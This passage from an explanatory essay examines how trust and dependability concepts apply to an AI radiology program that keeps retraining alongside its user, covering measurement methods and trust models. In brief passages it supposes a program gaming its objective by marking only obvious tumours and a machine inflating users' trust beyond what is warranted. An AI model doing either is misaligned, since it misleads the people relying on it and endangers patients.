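| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modification and repair | The hospital can retrain it, or restore the old version |

"Integrity" is easy to misread because it has different meanings in the two literatures. Mayer and colleagues use it to describe a person's principles, while engineers use it to describe whether a system is free of improper alterations. Avižienis and colleagues treat "improper" as broader than "unauthorised", so retraining ordered by the hospital itself could arguably breach integrity if the labels were bad.

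"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" defines trust as accepted dependence. One system depends on another to the extent that the other's dependability affects its own. Trust adds a judgement that this much dependence is acceptable. The judgement may be written into a contract, but it may also be unthinking, or even unwilling if there is no alternative. The paper also suggests measuring trust by how little a system does to tolerate another's failures. By this measure, a hospital that stops having a second doctor read each scan has increased its trust in the program, even if its staff feel no more confident in it. Trust in this engineering sense is therefore closer to what psychologists call reliance. If a tired radiologist accepts the program's marks despite doubting them, she trusts it in the engineering sense but not in the psychological one.

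Avižienis and colleagues group the ways of achieving dependability into four. Fault *prevention* keeps faults out, for instance by screening labels before retraining. Fault *tolerance* avoids failure despite faults, as when a second reader catches what the program missed. Fault *removal* reduces the number and severity of faults. Fault *forecasting* uses tools such as failure-rate statistics to estimate the number of present and future faults and their likely consequences.

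The taxonomy divides a system's life into development, which ends when the system passes its acceptance tests, and use. It can still cover a program that keeps changing, because it classes maintenance, including every modification made during use, as a development process. Each retraining can therefore introduce development faults, just as the original work could, and the hospital has the same reason to test for them. The definitions extend to systems that include people, but when the radiologist stops searching part of the lung, nobody has modified the system in a way that would prompt a test.

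### From a careless deletion to a missed tumour

In this vocabulary, a *failure* occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

Suppose a few of the spots near the collarbone that the radiologist now deletes at a glance are small tumours. After the hospital retrains the program on those deletions, the new version scores such spots too low. The flaw in its weights is a fault that people introduced unintentionally, and it stays dormant until a patient has a tumour there.

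In March such a patient arrives, and the scan activates the fault. The program computes a score just below the threshold for showing a mark. This low score is an error, but it might still do no harm if, for example, another part of the software compared the scan with the patient's previous one and raised an alarm. Nothing catches the error, so no mark appears and the program fails. The failure gives no signal, because a missed tumour looks the same on the screen as a healthy lung.

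The chain then repeats at the level of the hospital, where the program's failure is an external fault for the radiologist. If she searches the region herself and finds the tumour, the hospital's service has tolerated the fault. If she no longer looks there, she reports the scan as clear and the hospital's service fails too.

A common way to tolerate faults is to do the same job through two or more channels, assuming they will not fail together. Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a common cause *related*, and failures that arise from similar errors *common-mode* failures. The radiologist's habit of dismissing marks near the collarbone produced both the bad labels and her own lapse, so she and the program were not independent channels. Co-learning can create related faults like these even if the channels were independent when the hospital bought the program.

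The program might meet its contract throughout. If the hospital asked it to find nine tumours in ten, a version that misses the few near the collarbone could still pass. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for rather than by its specification, so they would count this as a failure and look for a fault in the specification. They add that people may recognise such failures only afterwards, from the consequences.

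### What people judge in a machine

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) is the main work connecting research on trust between people with the design of machines. It defines trust as an attitude towards an "agent", which can be a person or an automated system. The review uses trust to partly explain why people misuse or disuse automation. As an example of misuse, it describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Its example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

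Lee and See distinguish four things that other writers often treat as one. A person's *beliefs* about a machine shape her *attitude* towards it, which is trust. Trust shapes her *intention* to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to *behaviour*. Other factors, such as her workload and her confidence in her own skill, also affect this process. A radiologist may trust a program and still ignore it because it takes too long to load.

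The beliefs concern performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how well it has done it. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. For the hospital's program, performance might be the share of tumours it finds, process might be whether it has learned to recognise tumours or only some quirk of the old scanner, and purpose might be whether the vendor meant it for screening healthy adults or for following up known cancers.

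Performance corresponds roughly to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, make a similar translation, in which integrity becomes predictability or reliability. This loses part of what integrity means, since Mayer and colleagues insisted that a consistently selfish person is predictable without having integrity. The same would be true of a program that consistently favours its vendor's billing targets.

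For simpler machines the loss may not matter much. *Trust in automation. Part II* reports two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated process-control plant. Models of trust between people captured some important aspects of the operators' trust in the automation, but their trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Operators have little reason to wonder about a plant controller's intentions, so the result may not carry over to a machine that adapts to its user.

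Besides calibration, Lee and See consider the resolution and specificity of trust. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of a machine's capability. If the program's detection rate falls from 93 to 80 per cent and the radiologist's trust barely changes, her trust has poor resolution. *Functional specificity* is high when she trusts the program in the middle of the lung and not near the collarbone. *Temporal specificity* is high when her trust follows changes in the program promptly. Temporal specificity matters especially in co-learning, because trust that looks well calibrated on average over a year could include several weeks of overtrust after every update.

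Full calibration is a demanding standard. Liebherr and colleagues define trust for a given user, system and scenario, and call trust in a system calibrated only when it is calibrated for all users in all scenarios. A hospital with ten radiologists and twenty kinds of scan would have to check 200 combinations of radiologist and scan, and retraining the system once could undo the calibration of any of them.

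According to Lee and See, trust tends to matter less in stable, well-ordered settings, where people can follow procedures. It guides reliance when a machine is too complex to understand fully and the situation requires people to adapt. Co-learning therefore makes people depend more on trust, but it also makes the machine's track record, their most accessible evidence, less reliable as a guide.

### Is explainability part of dependability?

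McDermott's 2022 presentation to systems engineers, *A Systems Engineering Process to address Trust in Computing Systems and AI*, took the dependability taxonomy as the starting point for trust in AI. He named two kinds of trust, "engineered trust" and "contextual trust", but his slides do not define them. A natural reading is that engineers build and test the first, while people form the second in the setting where they use the system.

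McDermott then extended the taxonomy for security, adding confidentiality, authorisation and authentication to the attributes and compromise to the threats. For machine learning he added transparency and explainability, and asked whether explainability is a core attribute of such systems or only a way to reduce their error rates. He also changed the list of remedies to prevention, detection, recovery and removal. This list splits fault tolerance into detection and recovery but omits forecasting, the remedy that an assessor of a changing system needs most.

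His next slide lists error rates for the leading facial recognition algorithm in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: 4.1 per cent in 2014, 0.5 per cent in 2018 and 0.08 per cent in 2020. The roughly fiftyfold drop could support the view that explanations are a means to an end, since there is little to explain when a system almost never errs. But each figure describes one algorithm on one test, so a user can't learn from it which faces the algorithm gets wrong or how next year's version will perform under different lighting.

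SERC's *Archimedes Workshop 2024 Workshop Report* (2024), from a workshop with European partners, summarizes research on autonomous vehicles that treats explainability as a communication layer. Users and even auditors often cannot see the engineering that makes a vehicle trustworthy, so someone has to explain it to them. The underlying article, Hoppe's *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles* (2024), distinguishes technical trustworthiness, a sum of measurable properties, from trust, which depends heavily on each person's own assessment.

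The summary also tries to turn the three bases of interpersonal trust into engineering requirements. Ability is the easiest, because engineers know how to make components reliable, though a passenger may trust a car's brakes and still doubt its decisions about when to use them. For benevolence, engineers need ethics and law to help specify what counts as good behaviour. Integrity requires someone to set norms beforehand and compare the vehicle's behaviour with them afterwards, more than once if the vehicle keeps learning.

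*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations do not consistently increase trust and often reduce it. Perhaps they should not consistently increase it, since a reduction is welcome when the explanation reveals a real weakness. But people sometimes trust a system merely because it appears to explain itself.

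McDermott's question may therefore have different answers for different systems. For a frozen component that works on the same kind of input as in its tests, a low error rate could be enough, and explanation is a tool for achieving it. The radiologist needs more, because she must decide which marks to recheck and revise that decision whenever the program changes. Her ability to predict where the program will fail is the attribute worth specifying. An on-screen explanation might help her predict this, but the hospital would have to test whether it does.

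### Whose trust, and on what grounds

In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, SERC's chief scientist, Szajnfarber (2024), describes trust as a property of the relationship between user and system, and trustworthiness as a property of the system itself. She observes that developers look for accuracy, while domain experts, such as a radiologist diagnosing from an image, look for agreement with their own judgement. End users, such as passengers in a self-driving car, look for certification from a reputable source and no recent reports of serious crashes.

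All three kinds of evidence can become outdated or misleading when the system changes. An accuracy figure applies only to the version that was tested. The program agrees with the radiologist more often as it learns her habits, including the bad ones. A certificate may still be on display after the program has been retrained five times, and the patient is the person least able to tell that it is out of date.

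The expert's kind of evidence is also unavailable when the AI does something no expert has done before. Szajnfarber distinguishes systems that take over or assist with an existing task from those that solve a new, system-wide problem, where nobody knows what the answer should look like. If the hospital used AI to decide which patients across a region to scan first, no specialist could check its plan against one of her own.

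Philosophers, as Baltes and colleagues explain, distinguish *well-grounded* trust, which fits what the trusted party can do, from *justified* trust, which rests on good evidence. Someone who reads forged performance reports may have justified trust that is not well-grounded, while a lucky guess may produce well-grounded trust that is not justified. With co-learning, trust can be justified but not well-grounded even when the evidence is genuine. A radiologist who has studied last year's test report has good reasons to trust the program, but the program has changed since it was tested.

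An assessment of trustworthiness here has to consider the user as well as the system. IDA asks whether a system is likely enough to do what it should, and to avoid what it should not, given how its designers meant it to interact with people. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, note that trustworthiness can depend on who is doing the trusting. A program that misses tumours near the collarbone may be safe enough for a reader who always searches there and dangerous for one who doesn't. The program can therefore become less trustworthy if its user stops searching that area, even though the program itself hasn't changed.

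### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think the whole discussion rests on a mistake. Baltes and colleagues report that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI, dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense and accused companies of using it for "ethics washing".

The sceptics argue that trust is more than reliance because it exposes a person to betrayal. If a shelf collapses, its owner may be hurt and disappointed, but the shelf has not betrayed him. The hospital's program has no goodwill towards the radiologist to withdraw, and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. Mayer and colleagues similarly wrote that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. The sceptics' position is also practically appealing because it directs complaints about a bad version of the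 program to the people who trained and approved it.

Theories of interpersonal trust are usually applied to machines on the grounds that people treat machines as if they had intentions. For Mayer and colleagues, trust requires only that a person *perceive* the other party as acting with volition. Lee and See cite research in which dominant users tended to prefer software that told them "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Such findings justify using these theories to predict what people will do, but they don't show that the perceived intentions are real or that designers should encourage people to perceive them.

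Adaptive machines choose among courses of action according to some objective, which may not be the user's. Lyons, Clark and colleagues, in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, argue that people testing a system that can take the initiative need to understand its goals and social intent as well as the limits of what it can do. The National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022) describes how an AI system might act on more information than people have, so that its goals diverge from theirs and they distrust it even though it performs well. A better performance record would not resolve that difference in goals. Similarly, the robot that steered people towards the "better" bottle was worth following only if its reward matched what they wanted.

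The hospital would face a version of this problem if a program marked only obvious tumours because its score depended on how many marks the radiologist kept. The program's objective would conflict with her interests without any ill will being involved, and the hospital might miss this if it asked only about competence. It would find the conflict by also asking about benevolence, as long as it put that question in terms of what the program learns to maximise, who chose that objective and who benefits from it.

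Part of the dispute is then about which questions concern the system and which concern the people behind it. Tielman and colleagues describe *contractual trust*, a belief that the other party will keep to a specific agreement, which for an AI system places an obligation on its developer. In adapting the interpersonal model to coding assistants, Baltes and colleagues attribute benevolence and integrity largely to choices made by vendors and regulators. On this approach, the radiologist can judge the program's competence and objective, and reserve questions of goodwill and blame for the people behind it. She may find this separation harder to maintain in practice than in theory. Tielman and colleagues list as an open problem whether researchers can separate trust in an AI system from trust in the people behind it.

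This compromise leaves open whether trust rules out monitoring. Many philosophers hold that it does, and on that basis Ferrario and Loi, whom Baltes and colleagues cite, argue that explanations cannot directly contribute to trust because they are a form of monitoring. Mayer and colleagues define trust so that it can exist with or without monitoring. Their definition is more useful for a machine that may change, because a hospital that aimed to rely on such a machine without monitoring it would be making itself less likely to notice a bad update.

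Trust in co-learning might also run from machine to person, which Tielman and colleagues call *artificial trust*. An artificial agent keeps an internal estimate of a person's trustworthiness, based on past events, and uses it to decide whether to rely on them. The idea is controversial because some researchers regard trust as exclusively human and because people worry about a machine classing them as untrustworthy. But it could be useful in the hospital, where the retraining could give more weight to corrections from radiologists whose past corrections proved right. However, Tielman and colleagues point out that there is no easy ground truth for a person's trustworthiness. Biopsies would supply only some of it. A patient is unlikely to have one after a radiologist deletes the mark on their scan, so biopsies would rarely reveal careless deletions, which are the mistakes the hospital would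 want to find.

### Matching the concept to the question

Engineers often use the word "trust" without choosing among these meanings. Baltes and colleagues examined 2,670 papers published in leading software engineering conferences and journals between 2022 and 2024. Of the 58 that mentioned trust in their title or abstract, three defined it and one referred to an established model. In a separate sample from information systems research, 20 of 24 papers built on existing models. The two samples are not quite comparable, because the second came from a search for papers about trust, whereas papers in the first only had to mention it. However, a similar search within software engineering found 13 papers, of which only one cited Mayer and colleagues' definition. The review did not cover systems engineering, which is a different field.

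The omission affects how trust is measured. Baltes and colleagues criticise studies that equate developers' trust in a coding assistant with how often they accept its suggestions. Some of these studies were co-written by employees of companies with an interest in selling AI tools. Acceptance is a behaviour, and a deadline can increase it without changing developers' attitude to the assistant. Acceptance also doesn't show whether the suggestions deserved to be accepted. In the hospital, the radiologist might keep more of the program's marks because it has improved, because she is tired, or because it has stopped showing the difficult ones.

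An assessor can avoid much of this confusion by settling on the question before choosing the concept. The last column below shows what happens to each concept when the partner changes.

| Engineering question | Concept that answers it | Does it presuppose a stable partner? |
|---|---|---|
| Will she leave the program's answer unchecked when a mistake would matter? | Willingness to be vulnerable | Not by definition, but her willingness draws on results from earlier versions |
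| What is her trust based on? | Performance, process and purpose | Evidence about performance and process does; evidence about purpose lasts until someone changes the objective |
| Does the service fail too often or too badly? | Dependability | The machine may change if each modification counts as development; changes in the user escape notice |
| How did the hospital miss this tumour? | Fault, error and failure | No, if the hospital recorded which version and which reader were involved |
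| What protects the patient when the program fails? | Accepted dependence and fault tolerance | Yes, it assumes a reader who keeps checking and whose mistakes have separate causes |
| Does her trust fit what the program can do? | Calibration, resolution and specificity | Calibration holds only for the moment at which someone compares the two; temporal specificity describes how trust follows change |
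| Does she have good reasons for her trust? | Justified trust | Yes, because her evidence may concern a version no longer in use |
| Does the program work towards what she wants? | Benevolence, restated as a question about the training objective and the people who set it | Yes, until a retraining changes the objective |

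## Measuring a person's trust as it changes

To find out whether the radiologist's trust fits what the program can do, the hospital has to measure that trust repeatedly as she and the program change. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found that a third of the studies it covered measured trust only once. Only one study used a task that was itself risky, taking apart vehicle batteries for recycling. It is hard to argue that participants showed trust if they had nothing to lose.

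Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, counted thirty ways of measuring trust and sorted them into self-reports, behaviour and bodily signals. Self-reports mostly measure how trustworthy a person thinks the machine is and how much she trusts it. Behaviour shows the risks she takes in relying on it, and bodily signals reflect a mixture of her trust and her sense of danger.

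### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is a checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", from 1 to 7. Seven concern trust and five concern distrust, for example whether the system is deceptive. Its developers thought trust and distrust were opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12.

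Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested that assumption with 1,485 people. Each person watched two videos, one of an AI system working well and one of a system failing. The failures were a chatbot that got basic facts wrong and a self-driving car that seemed not to slow for a pedestrian. A model that put trust and distrust on one scale fitted the ratings poorly. A model with two separate scales fitted better, raising one index of fit from 0.887 to 0.952, where 0.95 counts as good. Another index improved but still missed its target, so the questionnaire needs more work even with two scales.

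A combined score can hide whether trust or distrust has changed. Suppose the radiologist's trust ratings average 5.5 and her distrust ratings 2.5, which gives a combined score of 5.5. If her distrust rises to 4.5 after a bad miss while her trust stays the same, the combined score falls to about 4.7. It would fall just as far if her distrust stayed the same and her trust dropped to about 4.1. In the first case she has become wary of harm, and in the second she has lost confidence in the program's ability. The hospital should respond differently to each, so it should keep the two scores separate.

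The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a 16-item questionnaire about trust in robots, separates trust in performance from moral trust. People can skip any item that doesn't apply to the machine. This is useful for a radiologist who might find it odd to rate a program's ethics, but it can make her scores hard to compare over time. If she starts answering the moral items after an update adds explanations to the program's output, her new average will include questions that her old one left out.

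Questionnaires also use different words for the same quality. Razin and Feigh's meta-analysis of trust questionnaires maps the terms of one onto those of another. Many researchers add to the problem by writing their own questionnaires. Kohn and colleagues found that these homemade scales, often a single question, were the most common measure. If a hospital changed its questionnaire halfway through the year, it could not tell whether a change in scores came from the new wording or from a change in trust.

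A radiologist won't fill in a 12-item questionnaire after every scan, but she could press a button to show whether her trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Kohn and colleagues call this method dynamic reporting. It catches rapid changes but gives only their direction, so the hospital would still need to use the full questionnaire occasionally.

### What she accepts

The hospital could avoid questions by recording how often the radiologist keeps the program's marks. This takes little effort and doesn't interrupt her, but a high acceptance rate is not evidence that her trust is well calibrated. Suppose two readers each see 100 marks, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong.

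| | Right marks accepted (of 80) | Wrong marks accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 60 | 15 | 75 | 0 |
| Reader B | 71 | 4 | 75 | 2.1 |

Readers A and B both accept 75 of the 100 marks, but A accepts right and wrong marks at the same rate, while B catches most of the errors. A third reader who accepted all 100 would have the highest acceptance rate and catch no errors.

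The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from her general readiness to say yes. If H is the share of right marks she accepts and F the share of wrong marks, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The first number, d′, measures how well her decisions separate right marks from wrong ones. The second, c, measures her readiness to accept, and becomes more negative as she accepts more freely. It is −0.67 for A and −0.19 for B.

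The acceptance rate can also change while the reader judges right and wrong marks exactly as before. If the program got worse and only half its marks were right, B would accept about 54 of 100 instead of 75.

To calculate H and F, the hospital has to know which marks were right. Biopsies would show this for only a few of the deleted marks, so the hospital would have to mix in old scans with confirmed results. It would also need many wrong marks. B accepted 4 of 20, but with so few cases her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 42 per cent. As the program improves, collecting enough errors takes longer, and by then the hospital may have retrained it. The hospital should also include scans where the program missed a tumour, because B's response to marks doesn't show whether she searches where there are none.

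Behaviour still doesn't reveal trust directly. B may reject wrong marks because she knows anatomy well, not because she knows the program's weaknesses. Some experiments have found large gaps between what people report and what they do. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes one such experiment with a conversational bot, in which the researchers named the gap the "trust reliance paradox".

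### Calibration error

To measure calibration, an assessor has to compare trust with performance. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using AI agents for everyday tasks, made this comparison for each plan. A person's trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan that experts had given full marks or distrusted any other plan. The method is simple, but it means that people should distrust even a plan that scored four out of five.

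A finer method asks the radiologist how often she expects the program to be right, and subtracts how often it is. The difference is her calibration error. Suppose she expects 80 per cent of the program's marks to be right, wherever they fall. The program is right 95 per cent of the time in the middle of the lung, where two thirds of its marks fall, and 50 per cent of the time near the collarbone. Overall it is right 80 per cent of the time, so her error appears to be zero. But her estimate is 15 points too low in the middle of the lung and 30 points too high near the collarbone. The average size of her error, weighted by the number of marks, is 20 points. An assessor should therefore calculate the error for each kind of case before averaging, and record whether she expected too much or too little, because the two lead to different mistakes.

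This method measures a person's belief about the system's reliability, which is only part of trust. But it puts that belief on the same scale as the system's actual reliability, so the two can be compared. A questionnaire score of 5.6 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate, so nobody can say whether it is too high.

### Signals from the body

Bodily signals could track trust from moment to moment without interrupting the person being measured. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower skin conductance, a sign of calm, tends to go with higher trust in automation. But a radiologist may also be calm because her cases are easy, so low skin conductance alone doesn't show that she trusts the system.

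Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, tried to infer trust from brain recordings. On each of four days, ten people checked a simulated satellite system that flagged troop movements. The system's reliability and style of explanation changed from day to day, and participants' pay depended on how well they corrected it. Every 30 seconds they moved a slider to rate their trust in it. A model that used the recordings and allowed for trust changing over time followed these ratings more closely than two simpler models did, although its average error was not significantly lower than that of the better of the two.

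The researchers trained the model on each person's own slider ratings, so it can estimate trust between ratings but can't correct for someone misreporting it. To use the model, a hospital would also have to fit its radiologists with electrodes. The slider ratings may be more useful than the model. In one trial a person's trust swung by 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, while another person's stayed within a range of 0.15 and a third's drifted slowly. A monthly questionnaire would probably suit the last two, but the first person's score would depend mostly on when the hospital asked.

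### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, estimate trust mainly from the machine's record of successes and failures, so the person has to report it only occasionally. Their model describes trust with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. One, α, grows with good experiences, and the other, β, grows with bad ones. Predicted trust is the average of the curve:

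trust = α / (α + β).

Each success adds wₛ to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The researchers fit wₛ, w_f and the starting values of α and β to each person. For most people w_f is larger, so a failure usually changes trust more than a success. Each new experience changes trust less as α and β grow, so trust stabilizes, which earlier experiments had also found.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. The drones flagged possible threats and were 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model received each person's first ten reports and every tenth one after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because Guo and Yang gave the older ones only the drones' record, although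 at least one could also have used people's behaviour. The new model worked less well for some participants whose trust fluctuated too much for it to track, and for four who almost always reported very low trust whatever the drones did.

Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability stays constant. To see what happens when it doesn't, suppose the radiologist starts with α = β = 2 and adds 1 to α for each success and 2 to β for each failure. The program gets 20 cases right, then its reliability falls to one half.

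| Stage | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 20 successes | 22 | 2 | 0.92 |
| After 10 more cases, half of them failures | 27 | 12 | 0.69 |
| After 40 cases at the lower reliability | 42 | 42 | 0.50 |
| In the long run | – | – | 0.33 |

Ten cases after the fall, her trust is still well above the program's reliability. A longer good record before the fall would widen this gap. If the program had started with 200 successes, her trust would still be about 0.95 at that point.

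In the long run, trust approaches

r·wₛ / (r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f),

where r is the machine's reliability. With r = ½, wₛ = 1 and w_f = 2, this is one third, which is too low. Her trust passes through the right value after 40 cases, on its way from too high to too low. An assessor who measured it only then would conclude that she was perfectly calibrated.

Calling one third "too low" assumes that trust and reliability share a scale. A radiologist who counts failures double because they harm patients may not be making a mistake. But then her trust is no longer an estimate of how often the program is right, so the hospital shouldn't subtract one from the other.

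### Adding forgetting

The response is slow because old cases count as much as new ones. A simple remedy is to shrink both totals before each update, for instance by multiplying them by 0.9. A case then loses about two thirds of its weight after ten more cases.

With this change, the radiologist's trust reaches 0.97 after the 20 successes, because her initial doubts have faded too. After ten more cases at the lower reliability, it is close to 0.5, compared with 0.69 without forgetting. It then falls further, and its long-run average is still about one third, because forgetting doesn't change the double weight on failures. Correcting this would require equal weights for successes and failures, which would fit most of the people in Guo and Yang's data less well.

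Forgetting also stops trust from settling. When her trust is near one third, a single failure lowers it to about 0.29 and a single success raises it to about 0.38, however long she has used the program. Faster forgetting makes these swings larger. The right rate of forgetting depends on how often the program changes, and people may not forget at that rate. A hospital would have to estimate each reader's rate from her trust reports, including some made after the program's reliability has changed.

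Forgetting can't help when the radiologist never learns the result. The Beta model assumes that a person sees at once whether the machine succeeded. If the program and the radiologist both miss a tumour, she sees the scan as a success, and her trust rises slightly. The hospital may not discover the miss until a year later, if at all.

### How trust breaks and recovers

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. In one, the robot fetched bricks, and in the other it reported how many were left in a store. The researchers measured trust repeatedly with a 14-item questionnaire. Trust rose after a success and dropped sharply after a failure. The robot then displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for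 a second chance, which restored 44 per cent of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38 per cent in the counting task.

The same people went through these events in sequence, so some of the recovery might have happened without an apology. Most of the recovery was in people's ratings of the robot's communication, while their ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This is reasonable, since an apology is no evidence of whether the robot will drop the next brick. If the robot is just as likely to fail again, the recovery may have left people's trust less well calibrated.

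Other attempts to repair trust have had mixed results. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to return trust to its earlier level, though the robot kept making mistakes, which may have left no time for trust to recover. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that verbal repairs lose their effect as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise leaves trust lower than a simpler repair would have. People generally prefer chatbot apologies that explain the error, but *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found little agreement about what a chatbot should say after making something up.

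A fault in one machine can also make people trust other machines less. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues) describes an experiment in which people supervising several unmanned aircraft checked the perfectly reliable ones more often when another was faulty. If the hospital uses several programs, a month of errors by one could therefore change how carefully the radiologist checks the others.

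Sometimes a failure has no visible effect. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (February 2016) described a mock evacuation that Paul Robinette and colleagues staged with 42 volunteers. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each person to a conference room while a hidden researcher controlled it. For some people, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the person opened the conference room door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had entered through.

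All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly. In some of the smaller follow-up tests with the other volunteers, an experimenter told people the robot had broken down, and they followed it anyway. Some people followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. But people can follow a robot without trusting it. Most of the volunteers were university students, who may have guessed that the fire was staged or assumed that the experimenters wanted them to follow the robot. According to *The Development of Overtrust*, people in the group's earlier virtual tests, where they faced no direct harm, had not followed a faulty robot. The difference could mean that danger increases overtrust, or that people in a real building defer more to whoever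 is running the study. A questionnaire just before the alarm might have helped show whether the bad demonstration had lowered the volunteers' trust without changing what they did.

Robinette and colleagues concluded that rescue robots must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*). Their follow-up tests cast doubt on the second option, since people who had heard that the robot was broken still followed it.

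### Longer studies

A one-hour laboratory study can't show how the radiologist's trust changes over a year, and longer studies are still uncommon. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) summarises two longer studies by Kahr and colleagues. In repeated legal decisions, people's trust depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and when its errors occurred. In a field study, logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Their trust may have been well calibrated, since an imperfect system can deserve trust, but the increase alone doesn't establish that.

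*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and suggests that their trust in AI for complex technical tasks may have moved towards over-reliance, beyond what they could check. However, they became more discriminating about when using AI was acceptable. In the last wave, about 70 per cent called it cheating in academic assessment but not in professional work. These are self-reports, and a person can have clear views about when to use AI and still miss its mistakes.

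Studies in everyday settings often last only days. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), gig drivers received recommended working hours from a tool on seven days within a fortnight. Short studies can also collect too little data to track calibration, meaning how closely trust matches what the system deserves. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), trust fell over 15 cases, but the researchers could not fit a reliable model of whether calibration was improving. To learn how trust changes as a machine changes, a hospital would need to measure trust and calibration for months, through several retrainings.

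### A machine that responds to trust

If software can estimate the radiologist's trust, it could also respond to it. de Visser and colleagues propose *mutually adaptive trust calibration*, in which the person and the machine continuously adapt their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour to each other to improve trust and team performance. Their definition of trust is unusual: a continuous process of setting and updating a policy for dealing with another agent in risky situations. This definition suits a machine better than one based on attitudes, since software can have a policy about when to rely on someone.

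The proposal separates passive from active calibration. In passive calibration, each partner watches the other, predicts how trustworthy the other is, assesses the risk of working together and decides how much to rely on the other. In active calibration, a partner deliberately tries to influence this process. The machine could use *repair* to raise trust that is too low, or *dampening* to lower trust that is too high, for example by pointing out its limitations. Over time the partners also build up relationship equity, the proposal's term for the running balance of helpful and harmful acts between them.

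In the hospital, the program might estimate from the radiologist's recent decisions that she trusts it too much near the collarbone. It could then hide its marks there until she had searched the area herself. If she was deleting correct marks in the middle of the lung, it could show her how many similar marks had been correct. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) suggests that a robot use the Beta model to estimate its teammate's trust and take that trust into account when deciding what to do.

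In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a working loop of this kind around a chatbot. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. A hidden observer sometimes introduced flaws, corrections or explanations into the chatbot's answers, and scored each as evidence for or against the chatbot's trustworthiness. The software combined these scores into an estimate of how much trust the chatbot deserved. It estimated each person's trust mostly from whether they accepted the answers, with a small weight on their ratings. It displayed a warning when the gap between the two estimates exceeded a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task.

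The experiment exposed several practical problems. The chatbot's initial score of 0.925 came from a general knowledge test, so the software classed every participant as undertrusting before they had asked anything. The estimate of a person's trust did not change after 16 of the 25 events that lowered the chatbot's score. When people trusted the chatbot too much and the software showed only the standard warning to check its output carefully, their estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. These numbers are small and come from a test of the software rather than of a remedy for overtrust, but they give little reason to rely on standing warnings.

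### Could the machine inflate trust?

A machine that can adjust people's trust can also raise it higher than is warranted. Vendors have a commercial reason to allow this, since people tend to use a product more when they trust it. As with flattery, training could produce this effect unintentionally if developers rewarded the machine for acceptance or high trust ratings.

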